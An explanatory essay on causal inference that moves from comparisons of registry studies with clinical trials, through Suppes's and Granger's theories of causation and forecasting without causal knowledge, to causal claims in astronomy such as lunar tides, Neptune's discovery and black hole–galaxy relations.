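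The registry analyses more often found differences where the trials had not. In 57 of the 92 cases where the trial found no significant difference in survival, the registry analysis did find one. Some of those differences may be real, because the typical trial had about 400 patients and the typical registry analysis more than 6,000. But a large sample also makes a small bias statistically significant. A doctor who trusted the registry would rarely have chosen the worse treatment where the trial had found a clear difference, but might often have believed in a benefit that did not exist.

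Branwen and the drug studies also mostly deal with different kinds of evidence. Branwen is concerned with any correlation that someone might take for a cause, such as one between diet and lifespan. RCT-DUPLICATE compared specific treatments for the same condition, in trials that its team chose because the important confounders were on record. Branwen's scepticism is a sensible starting point for a correlation when we know nothing else about it. It is less justified when researchers know why people got one treatment instead of the other, have measured those reasons, and follow everyone from the start of treatment.

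The amount of data matters much less than whether it captures how people were selected for treatment. Gordon and colleagues had thousands of variables for each Facebook user but still failed to match the experimental results, because their records did not fully capture how the ad auctions selected people. Dehejia and Wahba came close to the experimental result with about ten variables, and adding one more year of past earnings made a large difference.

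### When the two answers differ

An observational study can disagree with a trial without being wrong. Its patients may differ from those in the trial, as they did in the studies of hormones, or may take their drugs less reliably in ordinary practice. Even the estimate from LaLonde's experiment was $886, $1,794 or $306 depending on which trainees an analyst kept, though chance may explain some of the variation.

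If researchers count every agreement between an observational study and a trial as a success, and explain every disagreement by saying that the trial asked a different question, no result could count against their method. To prevent this, they could state before seeing the trial's results which design differences matter and in which direction those differences should change the estimate. Wang and Schneeweiss acknowledge that the effects of chance, confounding and design differences are difficult to separate once the results are in.

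Observational estimates can also be compared with trials only on questions where someone could run a trial. Doctors will usually randomise patients only if they are unsure which treatment is better. In such cases their ordinary prescribing may depend less on how ill a patient is, which would make confounding weaker than it is for other questions. But the effects in these trials are often modest, unlike that of smoking on lung cancer, so a small bias in the observational estimate can reverse the conclusion.

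Of the 106 comparisons in the 2026 review, 99 concerned drugs, and Wang and colleagues excluded studies of behaviour, education and government policy. The good average agreement is therefore little evidence that observational studies of diet or schooling are reliable.

Researchers can sometimes use observational records to study people whom a trial left out, such as pregnant women or older people with several illnesses. They first reproduce the trial's result in patients like those in the trial, then apply the same method to the excluded group. Reproducing the result makes it more likely that the records and the analysis are sound. But doctors may have different reasons for giving a drug to a pregnant woman than to other patients, and the records may omit those reasons.

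## Prediction without causal knowledge

The hospital whose doctors mostly treated severe cases can predict next year's recovery rate among treated patients without knowing whether its treatment works. Last year 58% of them recovered. If similar patients arrive and the doctors keep choosing whom to treat in the same way, about 58% of those treated will recover, whether the treatment helps or the doctors are secretly picking the fit patients. The hospital needs to know which explanation is right only if it wants to change who gets the treatment.

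Prediction, in this sense, means inferring what people will observe if nobody interferes with the system. It requires a regularity that continues to hold, but not an understanding of what produces the regularity. Some very successful forecasters knew nothing about the causes of what they predicted, or were wrong about them.

### Eclipses

Babylonian astronomers noticed that eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, a period now called the Saros. It lasts 6,585 days and about 8 hours, or a little over 18 years. Brack-Bernsen and Steele report in *Eclipse Prediction and the Length of the Saros in Babylonian Astronomy* that the extra hours vary between about 6 and 9. For example, a total solar eclipse crossed Europe on 11 August 1999, and another crossed the United States 6,585 days and 7 hours later, on 21 August 2017.

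*Babylonian Predictions of Lunar and Solar Eclipse Times* compares the ancient forecasts with modern calculations. The predicted times of lunar eclipses were typically wrong by just over an hour. All 61 solar predictions matched an eclipse visible somewhere on Earth, though often far from Babylon. The predicted times of solar eclipses were typically wrong by just under two hours.

The Saros works because an eclipse requires a new or full moon close to the plane of the Earth's orbit. The Moon crosses that plane in the same direction every 27.21 days, and 242 of these intervals take almost exactly as long as 223 lunar months. People can use the cycle to predict eclipses without knowing this. According to *Studies in Babylonian Lunar Theory*, the method involved little mathematics beyond "recognizing simple periodicities", perhaps with some adjustments to fit the records.

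Knowing more can still improve a forecast. The Saros alone does not show where on Earth a solar eclipse will be visible. UNLV's *The Saros cycle and Edmond Halley* describes Halley's forecast of the total eclipse of 3 May 1715 as one of the first precise ones. Halley could draw on Newton's theory of the Moon's motion, and his predicted time was off by about four minutes.

### Planets

In the second century, the astronomer Claudius Ptolemy calculated the positions of the planets on the assumption that they moved around a stationary Earth. His results were usually right to within a degree or two, although the planets actually move around the Sun.

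A simplified version with circular orbits shows how this is possible. Let E be the arrow from the Sun to the Earth and M the arrow from the Sun to Mars. Someone on Earth then sees Mars in the direction

M − E

In Ptolemy's model, Mars moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around the Earth on a larger circle. If M and E are the positions of Mars and the Earth relative to the Sun, the position of Mars relative to the Earth is M − E. If the large circle reproduces M and the small one reproduces −E, their sum is also M − E, and Mars appears in the same place in the sky as in a Sun-centred model. Ptolemy chose the sizes of the circles to fit observations. He gave the small circle a radius of 39.5 units and the large one a radius of 60, a ratio of 0.658. This is close to the Earth's average distance from the Sun divided by that of Mars, which is 0.656.

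The two arrangements imply different effects of an intervention. About every 26 months, Mars appears to move backwards for several weeks. If the Earth orbits the Sun, holding the Earth still would stop E from changing, and the backward motion would disappear. In Ptolemy's arrangement, the Earth is already still and Mars itself moves backwards, so the backward motion would continue. As with the two systems of equations that produced the same correlation, observing Mars's position in the undisturbed sky could not show which arrangement was right.

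Ptolemy's theory of the Moon predicted its direction well, but observations of the Moon's apparent width could count against it. The theory implied that the Moon's distance from the Earth varied by nearly a factor of two, so the Moon should sometimes look almost twice as wide as at other times, and it never does. *Granger Causality* (Hendry, 2017) uses Ptolemy's system as an example of a false theory that can have supporting evidence.

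### Tides

A 13th-century table for London Bridge listed high water as 48 minutes later each day, more than 400 years before Newton explained the tides by gravity. Its compilers only had to notice that the timing of the tides followed the Moon.

Modern tide tables use a method that William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, developed in the 1860s. It treats the height of the water at time t as an average level plus a sum of regular waves:

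h(t) = h₀ + A₁ cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂ cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

The speeds ω come from the known motions of the Moon and Sun. The largest term usually follows the Moon and repeats every 12.42 hours, while another follows the Sun and repeats every 12 hours. The sizes A and timings φ depend on the shape of the coast and seabed, and the forecaster finds them by fitting the formula to past measurements at the harbour.

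Suppose the lunar term at a harbour has an amplitude of 2 metres and the solar term 0.7 metres. When the two terms peak together, about every 15 days, the water rises 5.4 metres from low to high tide. About a week later they partly cancel, and it rises only 2.6 metres. The forecaster does not have to know why the lunar term is 2 metres here and 0.5 metres elsewhere on the coast, because the measurements already include the seabed's effect on the water.

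### Suppes's theory of causes

Some writers have tried to define causation by prediction. Patrick Suppes proposed in 1970 that an event C is a prima facie cause of a later event E if C makes E more probable:

P(E | C) > P(E)

This makes a low barometer reading a prima facie cause of a storm. Suppes therefore added that C is a *spurious* cause if there is some still earlier event D such that

P(E | C, D) = P(E | D) and P(E | C, D) ≥ P(E | C)

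Once we know that the air pressure was low, the barometer reading doesn't help us predict the storm any better, so the reading is a spurious cause. A genuine cause is a prima facie cause that is not spurious.

Henschen's *Causality and probability* discusses an example that Suppes himself considered. A golfer's shot hits a branch and bounces into the hole. Hitting a branch normally makes a shot less likely to go in, but here it caused the ball to land in the hole. Suppes replied that the probability may go up once we account for the angle at which the ball bounced. That saves the definition of a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect, but we would choose the angle as background information only because we already think the branch was the cause.

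Holland found a different problem by applying the definition to a randomised experiment. In an invented example of this problem, half the patients have a mild form of a disease, and a coin toss decides who gets a drug.

| Patients | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 90% |
| Severe | 50% | 30% |
| All | 70% | 60% |

The drug is a prima facie cause of recovery, since 70% of those who take it recover, compared with 65% of all patients. Let D be having the mild form. Among mild cases, the drug makes no difference to the probability of recovery, which is higher than 70%. Both conditions hold, so the drug is a spurious cause, even though it saves one severe patient in five. Holland thought it more accurate to say that the drug has no effect in one subgroup. Suppes had other definitions of a spurious cause, and requiring the drug to make no difference in *every*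 subgroup would avoid this result.

### Granger causality

Economists often work with time series, repeated measurements of quantities such as prices and output. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed a definition of causation for data of this kind. Let Ω stand for all the information in the world up to time t. X causes Y, in Granger's sense, if leaving the history of X out of Ω changes the probabilities for the next value of Y:

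P(Y at t + 1 | Ω) ≠ P(Y at t + 1 | Ω without X)

Nobody has all the information in the world, so economists use a short list of variables. In the simplest case they fit an equation such as

yₜ₊₁ = a·yₜ + b·xₜ + error

and conclude that X Granger-causes Y if b is clearly different from zero.

Whether one variable Granger-causes another can depend on which other variables the analysis includes. Henschen describes how the economist Christopher Sims found in 1972 that the money supply Granger-caused gross national product (GNP), and not the other way round. When Sims later added prices and interest rates, the result disappeared, and money accounted for only 4% of the variation in GNP.

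Holland's main objection to Suppes's and Granger's theories was that the causes they identify are provisional. He argued that a genuine cause in Suppes's theory is genuine "only temporarily", until a clever analyst finds the event that makes it spurious, and he thought the same was true of Granger's causes.

The objection is stronger against the tests than against Granger's definition. In the definition, Ω already contains everything, so economists who get a different answer when they include more variables have corrected a mistake about X. Researchers similarly revise their estimates of an average causal effect when they discover a new confounder.

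Granger causality can also fail to identify a cause when the effect is perfectly predictable from its own past. If someone could calculate the tides exactly from their past heights, the position of the Moon would add nothing to the forecast, so the Moon would not Granger-cause the tides.

### What the definition shows in an experiment

Holland also showed that Granger's idea has a clear causal meaning when treatment is assigned at random. Let S be the treatment, Y the observed outcome and Z any facts about the patients from before treatment.

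1. If S does not Granger-cause Y, then treated and untreated patients with the same Z have the same distribution of outcomes: P(Y = y | S = t, Z = z) = P(Y = y | S = c, Z = z).
2. The observed outcome is Yt for treated patients and Yc for the others. Because S is random, each group represents all patients with that Z, so P(Yt = y | Z = z) = P(Yc = y | Z = z).
3. Equal distributions have equal means, so the average causal effect is zero for every value of Z.

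If the treatment has no effect on anyone, S will not Granger-cause Y in a randomised experiment. But S can also fail to Granger-cause Y when the treatment does have effects. For example, a treatment that lengthens some lives and shortens others can leave the distribution of survival times unchanged, and then knowing who received it does not improve the forecast.

Without randomisation, we can't even tell whether a treatment has an effect by checking whether it helps forecast outcomes. Knowing who received a useless treatment can improve the forecast if the hospital favours fit patients. Knowing who received an effective one can add nothing if doctors give it mainly to patients who would otherwise do badly and the benefit happens to cancel their disadvantage.

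### Granger's side

Granger wanted a definition of causality that economists could apply to data. They can rarely run an experiment on a national economy, but they can check whether a variable improves their forecasts. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in *Clive Granger*, explain that he meant economists to check this by building a model from one period and using it to predict another. He was disappointed that most people instead tested how well their models fit data they already had.

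In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) ran a test of the kind Granger wanted. They could not reject the hypothesis that total advertising has no effect, in Granger's sense, on total consumer spending, but they found some evidence that spending may cause advertising.

Testing a model on new data protects against patterns that arose by chance in the old data, but not against those produced by a common cause. A barometer will keep predicting storms in every new year. Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger* notes that Granger's concept is about predictability, not control, and that he called it simply "causality", while later writers always call it "Granger causality". The longer label is better because someone choosing variables for a forecast needs to know exactly what Granger's test measures. Hendry criticises the test as evidence of causation but still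 considers it important in many areas of economic modelling.

### When acting on a forecast goes wrong

*Causality in Economics and Econometrics* (Hoover, 2006) quotes David Hume, who thought it important for public affairs to "distinguish between a cause and a concomitant effect". A government that confuses them may try to change an outcome by changing something that only predicts it. For example, even if money helps to predict GNP, the US central bank may not be able to raise GNP by creating more money. Businesses might borrow more when they expect to expand, so that money and output both reflect their plans.

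A government can also overlook something that works. A heating system might keep a room at exactly 20 degrees by burning more fuel on colder days. The temperature never changes, so the amount of fuel does not help predict it, but the room would get cold if someone turned the heating off. A central bank that perfectly stabilised the economy would look just as ineffective. Buiter (1986), in *Granger-Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness*, concluded from examples of effective policies that Granger's test gives no information about whether a policy works. After Granger commented on the examples, Buiter showed that the conclusion still held when governments had imperfect control and models of the economy.

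Forecasts can fail even if nobody intervenes on the predictor, because the process behind the regularity may change. Hendry gives the example of exchange rates. Under the gold standard, flows of money between countries determined their interest rates. Now that many currencies float, interest rates can affect the flows. An economist who relied on the old pattern would get the direction of influence wrong. Hendry and Teräsvirta write that unexpected shifts have continued to make economic forecasts fail, despite Granger's repeated work on the problem.

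Tide tables fitted to past records also cannot predict the effect of changing the coast. In 1932 the Dutch finished a dam that closed off the Zuiderzee, a large inlet of the North Sea, and the tides along the coast outside it became higher. Fitting the old harbour records more closely would not have predicted this. A committee under the physicist Hendrik Lorentz had calculated the increase in advance by working out how water moves through the channels and how a dam would change that movement.

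### Why the sky is easier

Astronomers can usually ignore these dangers. People cannot move the Moon or the planets, either to cause an eclipse or to keep them on course. Publishing a prediction does not affect these motions either, whereas a recession forecast may lead people to spend less. The motions also change very slowly compared with a human life.

The patterns used to predict eclipses change over time. A series of eclipses separated by 223 months ends after roughly 13 centuries because the cycles behind it do not match perfectly. The Earth's rotation is also slowing, so a calculation that assumes it has always turned at today's rate would be more than three hours off for the total eclipse that Babylonians watched in 136 BC.

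The motto "no causation without manipulation" restricts only causal claims, so accurate eclipse forecasts are not a counterexample to it, even though nobody can manipulate the Moon. A Babylonian who used one eclipse to predict another 223 lunar months later did not have to believe that the first caused the second. A counterexample would have to be a claim that one body affects another, such as that the Moon raises the tides, and an accurate tide table is not enough to establish that.

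## Causal claims in astronomy

"The Moon raises the tides" is one of the best-supported causal claims, although nobody can move the Moon. If Holland's motto excluded it, most people would reject the motto rather than the claim. Whether the motto excludes it depends on how broadly one reads Holland's phrase "in principle".

### The Moon and the tides

The Moon pulls on the near side of the Earth more strongly than on the Earth's centre, and on the centre more strongly than on the far side. These differences stretch the oceans and raise the tides. Let M be the Moon's mass, d its distance from the Earth's centre, r the Earth's radius and G the gravitational constant. For each kilogram of water on the near side, the difference in pull is

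GM/(d − r)² − GM/d² ≈ 2GMr/d³

The tidal force therefore falls with the cube of the distance. If the Moon were 10% farther away, its tidal force would be 1/1.1³ ≈ 0.75 of what it is now, so its tides would be about 25% weaker. The cube law also explains why the Sun, which pulls on the Earth almost 180 times as strongly as the Moon does, has less than half the Moon's effect on the tides.

The claim that the Moon's distance affects the tides has the form Holland wanted, since it compares what the same oceans would do with the Moon at two distances. The difficulty is moving the Moon without disturbing the oceans in another way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward points out that another massive body could move the Moon, but its own gravity would also act on the tides, so it would fail his condition M2, as perhaps every real process would. He thinks the causal claim is still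 true, because we can calculate from Newton's theory what the tides would be if only the Moon's distance were different.

Woodward may be conceding more than he needs to. A passing body could move the Moon and be far away by the time anyone measured the tides. The Moon's distance also varies on its own, because its orbit is not a circle. About every four weeks it goes from roughly 363,000 kilometres away to 405,000 and back. At the far point it is 12% more distant than at the near point, and its tidal force is about 28% weaker. Forecasters allow for this in tide tables with a term that repeats every 12.66 hours. This variation is not strictly an intervention, because nothing external sets the distance, but it is a change of about the right size that does not otherwise affect the oceans.

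Hitchcock worried about solving the equation backwards. Woodward answered, in the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that no possible intervention on the tides would change the Moon's pull. The dam across the Zuiderzee supports him, since it raised the tides without affecting the Moon.

Over long periods his answer is not quite right. The Earth's rotation carries the tidal bulges slightly ahead of the Moon, and their gravity pulls the Moon forward into a higher orbit, about 3.8 centimetres farther away each year. The tides therefore weaken the Moon's later pull by about one part in five billion a year. But this is a separate process with its own equation. Someone who solved the original equation for the Moon's pull would wrongly conclude that a dam changes that pull at once.

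### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers could see the Moon long before they used it to explain the tides, but the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred causes that nobody had yet seen. He made two such inferences using the same reasoning, and one of them was correct.

By 1845, Uranus was about two arcminutes (a thirtieth of a degree) from the position astronomers had calculated from the pull of the Sun and the known planets. Either something unknown was pulling on it, or Newton's law of gravity did not hold exactly so far from the Sun. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, took the second possibility seriously. Le Verrier assumed the law was right and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle searched for it from Berlin and found Neptune within one degree of the calculated position.

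Le Verrier had put Neptune about 20% too far from the Sun and estimated its mass at about twice the true value. These errors partly cancelled, because a heavier planet farther away can have a similar pull. Finding Neptune where he predicted therefore confirmed that it existed, but not everything he had assumed about it.

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so the point where the planet is closest to the Sun moves round. In 1859, Le Verrier announced that this point was moving faster than the known planets could explain. Later measurements put the excess at 43 arcseconds a century, or one degree in about 8,400 years. He proposed that a planet or a group of small bodies orbited inside Mercury's path. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and people began calling the supposed planet Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, including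 during eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting.

In 1894, Asaph Hall tried changing the law of gravity instead. If gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 rather than 2, Mercury's orbit would turn at the observed rate. But Hall had chosen that number to fit Mercury, and it later proved inconsistent with the motion of the Moon.

Einstein solved the problem in 1915 with general relativity. For a planet at average distance a from the Sun, in an orbit of eccentricity e (a measure of how far it is from a circle), the theory implies that each orbit turns by an extra

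6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)) radians

where M is now the Sun's mass and c the speed of light. For Mercury this is about 0.104 arcseconds. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds, and Einstein had no number to adjust.

Le Verrier could not have learned from the orbits of Uranus and Mercury alone that the first called for a new planet and the second for a new law. Other evidence distinguished the two cases. Astronomers could see Neptune's reflected light and track its motion against the stars. Within weeks of the planet's discovery, William Lassell found its moon Triton, whose orbit let astronomers calculate Neptune's mass without using Uranus. Vulcan should also have had visible effects, such as regularly crossing the face of the Sun, but nobody could find them. General relativity also implied that the Sun bends starlight, which astronomers tested during the eclipse of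 1919 and have since measured much more precisely.

Astronomers still face this kind of choice. Stars in the outer parts of galaxies orbit too fast for the visible matter to hold them. Most astronomers infer that there is unseen "dark matter", while a minority propose changing the law of gravity instead. As with Uranus and Mercury, the orbits alone are not enough to show which explanation is right.

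### Experiments, comparisons and collisions

Some of the evidence for causal claims in astronomy comes from manipulation on Earth. In 1798, Henry Cavendish measured the gravity of lead balls by moving the large ones from one side of a suspended rod to the other and seeing how far the rod turned. A law tested on lead balls might not hold at the scale of planets. Newton had already checked whether gravity on Earth extends to the Moon. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, so by the inverse-square law gravity there should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker than at the surface. That is 0.0027 metres per second squared, which matches the Moon's acceleration towards the Earth.

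Astronomers can also compare many objects that differ naturally. *Causal Discovery in Astrophysics* (Jin, Pasquato and colleagues, 2024) mentions several examples. Ellison and colleagues matched merging galaxies with similar galaxies that were not merging, to estimate how mergers affect activity around the central black hole. Catelan and colleagues paired globular clusters, which are dense balls of old stars, by chemical composition and other properties, to learn why only one cluster in a pair had a group of unusually hot stars. These studies rely on ignorability as much as a study of hospital records does, since merging galaxies may differ from their matches in unmeasured ways.

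Some events come close to being experiments. Pang and colleagues used a supernova in a nearby group of young stars to estimate the effect of such an explosion on star formation. The comet collisions with Jupiter in July 1994 were good examples of interventions without an agent. More than 20 pieces of a comet hit the planet, and dark marks appeared where they struck. Astronomers had calculated the impact times in advance, and nothing else about Jupiter had changed that could explain marks in those places at those times.

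NASA has carried out at least one astronomical experiment, although astronomers often write that experiments are impossible in their field. In September 2022, it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos. The collision shortened the moon's orbital period of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 33 minutes. Because NASA manipulated the cause, this causal claim satisfies even Holland's strictest requirement, but nobody can run such an experiment on a galaxy.

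### Galaxies and their black holes

Most large galaxies have an enormous black hole at the centre. Galaxies with heavier black holes tend to have a wider spread of speeds among the stars near the centre, known as velocity dispersion. This correlation could arise because the galaxy controls how much the black hole grows, or because the black hole shapes the galaxy by heating and driving out the gas from which new stars form, a process called feedback.

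Causal discovery methods can sometimes tell such explanations apart using other variables. Suppose A and B each have a correlation of 0.5 with C. If C caused both and nothing else connected them, the correlation between A and B would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If A and B separately caused C, it would be zero. Measuring this correlation can therefore rule out one of these explanations without an intervention.

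Mario Pasquato, Andrea Macciò and colleagues first applied this idea to black holes in a pilot study, *Causa prima* (2023). They concluded that a galaxy's central density and velocity dispersion cause the mass of its black hole. Much the same team then carried out the larger 2024 study, which separated galaxies by type. Jin and colleagues used 101 nearby galaxies:

- 35 ellipticals, which are old, contain little gas and have grown through many mergers;
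- 28 spirals, which still have plenty of gas and have probably never had a major merger;
- 38 lenticulars, which have a disc but no spiral arms and fall between the other two.

They had seven measurements for each galaxy: the black hole's mass, the velocity dispersion, the size and density of the central bulge, the total mass of the stars, the colour, and the rate of star formation relative to stellar mass. They used only black holes whose masses astronomers had measured directly, for example from the motion of nearby gas or stars. Other methods estimate the mass from its known relation with velocity dispersion, which would have built one causal direction into the data.

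Seven variables allow 1,138,779,265 different causal graphs without loops. Jin and colleagues initially gave every graph the same probability, then calculated how well each one fitted the data. The probability of a particular arrow is the sum of the resulting probabilities of all the graphs that contain it. The probability that velocity dispersion directly affects black hole mass was 78% in ellipticals, 72% in lenticulars and 22% in spirals. Without any data, it would have been 29%.

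Jin and colleagues interpreted this as a reversal. In spirals, the black hole heats the gas and slows star formation. By the time a galaxy has become an elliptical, little gas is left to heat, and the black hole grows mainly when its galaxy merges with another.

The evidence about causal direction is better for ellipticals than for spirals. In the graphs that best fitted the ellipticals, black hole mass was always an effect. In the best set of graphs for the spirals, black hole mass had links with four other properties, but the data did not determine the direction of any single link. Either the black hole affects all four properties, or one of them affects the black hole and the black hole affects the other three. That makes five arrangements, which fit the data equally well, and the method treats them as equally probable. Any one property is therefore an effect of the black hole in four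 of the five. Some of the preference for "black hole affects galaxy" may come from this way of counting graphs rather than from the galaxy data.

The method also assumes that no unmeasured variable affects two or more of the measured ones. Jin and colleagues tried another method that allows hidden causes, and the general pattern remained, but hidden causes could have produced the links with black hole mass. They suggested that the amount of gas might be one such cause in elliptical galaxies. They also had to assume that causes do not run in a loop, although galaxies feed black holes, which in turn heat the galaxies. They defended this assumption by arguing from theories of galaxy formation that one direction is much stronger in each type of galaxy. That is reasonable, but the result then partly depends on the theories it supports.

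Separating the galaxies by type could also create associations that are not causal. If black holes help to turn spirals into ellipticals, as Jin and colleagues believe, a galaxy's type is partly an effect of its black hole. Looking only at galaxies of one type is then like comparing only patients who saw a specialist.

The pattern held when Jin and colleagues left out one galaxy at a time, allowed for measurement errors, or added the galaxies' distances as a variable. They also tested the method on galaxies from a computer model, where they knew the right answer and, unlike with real galaxies, could manipulate the cause. In one version they switched off the black holes' influence, and the method correctly found that galaxies affected black holes and not the reverse.

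### Newer studies

In *Causal Reversal in the M•–σ0 Relation*, Davis, More and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on 55 galaxies from a more detailed simulation, using five of the variables. They compared real spirals with simulated galaxies that were still forming stars, and real ellipticals with simulated galaxies that had largely stopped. The table gives the probability of a direct effect in each direction.

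| Galaxies | Velocity dispersion affects black hole | Black hole affects velocity dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Real ellipticals | 78% | 19% |
| Simulated, star formation over | 69% | 18% |
| Real spirals | 22% | 62% |
| Simulated, still forming stars | 33% | 58% |

The simulation also let them follow galaxies through time. The black hole was the more likely cause until about 430 million years before star formation peaked. The likely direction then went back and forth until the last 650 million years or so, when velocity dispersion was consistently the more likely cause.

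This agreement is encouraging but provides limited support, because the programmers had included black hole feedback in the simulation and adjusted it to reproduce the observed relations between black holes and galaxies. The results show that the real data are compatible with feedback of this kind, but they don't show that other explanations would fit the data less well.

Davis and colleagues used the result to revise estimates of black hole masses in the early universe. Astronomers usually fit black hole mass as a function of velocity dispersion. For galaxies still forming stars, Davis and colleagues took mass to be the cause, so they fitted velocity dispersion as a function of mass and then solved for mass. At a velocity dispersion of 100 kilometres per second, the usual formula gives about 7.5 million times the Sun's mass, and theirs gives about 1.2 million. For early galaxies the two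 estimates can differ by a factor of about 100, enough to make some apparently oversized black holes look normal.

Someone who wants to estimate the masses of black holes in more galaxies of the same kind should fit mass directly, whether or not mass is the cause. The causal direction matters when the new galaxies may differ from the old ones, since the effect of mass on velocity dispersion could stay the same even if typical masses do not. Davis and colleagues need that effect to have been the same in the early universe as in the 28 nearby spirals they used.

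Desmond and Ramsey (2025), in *The causal structure of galactic astrophysics*, consider most earlier samples in this field too small to be representative, including the 101 galaxies. They analysed 445,763 galaxies with a method that allows for hidden causes. The method was correct about 90% of the time on artificial data with a known causal structure. They found that mass and recent star formation affect a galaxy's brightness and that brightness affects its size, but found no direct link between recent star formation and size. For several links involving mass, star formation and the galaxy's shape, they could not determine the direction or rule out a hidden cause. They did not include black hole mass, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts the reversal.

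Some of their arrows describe the survey rather than the galaxies. Distance appears as a cause of mass because faint galaxies are hard to see from far away, so the distant ones in the catalogue tend to be heavy. Moving a galaxy farther off would not make it heavier, as Desmond and Ramsey recognise. They also say that their measure of shape stands in for a history of mergers and other processes. "The effect of shape on size" then has the same problem as the effect of BMI, because a galaxy can acquire the same shape in several ways, and even a perfect graph would not specify which change in shape to imagine.

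Methods like these are easiest to trust where astronomers already know the physics. *Causal Discovery of Latent Variables in Galactic Archaeology* (2025) proposes the history of stars as a test because the physics is fairly well understood, though nobody can observe where in a galaxy a star was born. *ASTRA* (2026) describes an automated system that recovered the expected relations for 995 nearby stars, such as how a star's apparent brightness depends on its distance and true brightness. The paper presents this as a check on the software, not a discovery.

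### Causes and the whole universe

Something outside a galaxy could act on it, but nothing is outside the universe as a whole. Pearl wrote that if a model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". If someone claims that the state of the entire universe today causes its state tomorrow, no intervention on that cause is possible, because nothing outside it exists to change it.

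Pearl's remark does not rule out ordinary causal claims in cosmology. Each slightly denser region of the early universe had surroundings and could have been less dense, so one can say that such regions grew into galaxies. No human could have existed then to change anything, which is a problem for theories that define causes by human action but not for Woodward's.

The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger disagrees with Pearl even about the universe as a whole. He thinks we can easily imagine the universe in a different state today and use the laws of physics to work out what would follow. Woodward replies that we could just as easily use the laws to work out what yesterday would have been like, but would not conclude that today causes yesterday. This is a good reply if all we do is choose a state and calculate, so Reutlinger would need a further reason to calculate only forwards.

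Reutlinger also thinks that Woodward's interventions are unnecessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, he would replace them with what the philosopher David Lewis called miracles, small violations of the laws of nature that change the supposed cause and nothing else. Luke Glynn made a similar proposal, partly to avoid defining causes in terms of causes. This works well for the Moon, since we can imagine it suddenly being 10% farther away without asking what moved it. But Woodward doubts that anyone could decide where to put the miracle in a more complicated system without already knowing some of the system's causal structure.

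He also thinks the two approaches give different verdicts in fundamental physics. In general relativity, the field equations relate matter and energy to the geometry of space and time. We can calculate the geometry for different distributions of matter, which makes matter look like the cause. But we cannot specify the distribution of matter without using the geometry, so no intervention could change the matter and affect the geometry only through that change. Woodward therefore finds it arguable that the relation is a law but not a causal one. This does not undermine the explanation of Mercury's orbit, because the claim that the orbit would turn by a different amount if the Sun were lighter is about two bodies, not the field equations.

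Entangled particles are the other disputed case. Woodward and most physicists deny that one particle's spin causes the other's, because nobody can use one spin to control the other, but some philosophers disagree.

Mathias Frisch argues that physicists rely on causal ideas more than Woodward and others have allowed, for example in classical electromagnetism. In *Interventionism*, Marcellesi argues that Woodward's account has a different problem, which concerns the sense in which interventions must be possible, and that this problem has no easy fix. The cases from physics partly support Marcellesi, because people who agree on the equations still disagree about which interventions are possible.

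The Moon raises the tides and Neptune disturbs the orbit of Uranus, although people can't move either body. These examples refute the narrowest reading of "in principle", on which people must be able to carry out the experiment.

Le Verrier's claim that an unknown planet was disturbing Uranus also counts against the reading on which the laws of nature must permit the experiment, at least if the experiment may change nothing but the cause. He was comparing Uranus's actual orbit with the one it would follow if that planet, Neptune, were not there. No physically possible process could make Neptune vanish and leave everything else in place. If Neptune had never formed, Uranus might have ended up in a different orbit for other reasons. The comparison still makes sense, because we can leave Neptune out of the calculation.

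The widest reading of Holland's motto is compatible with causal claims in astronomy. It requires only that we can describe the change in the cause without contradiction, although we also need a well-tested theory to work out what would follow. Claims about the effects of the Moon and Neptune easily meet this requirement. A claim about the effect of a galaxy's shape does not meet it until someone specifies the change in shape, and a claim about the effect of the state of the whole universe may not meet it at all.
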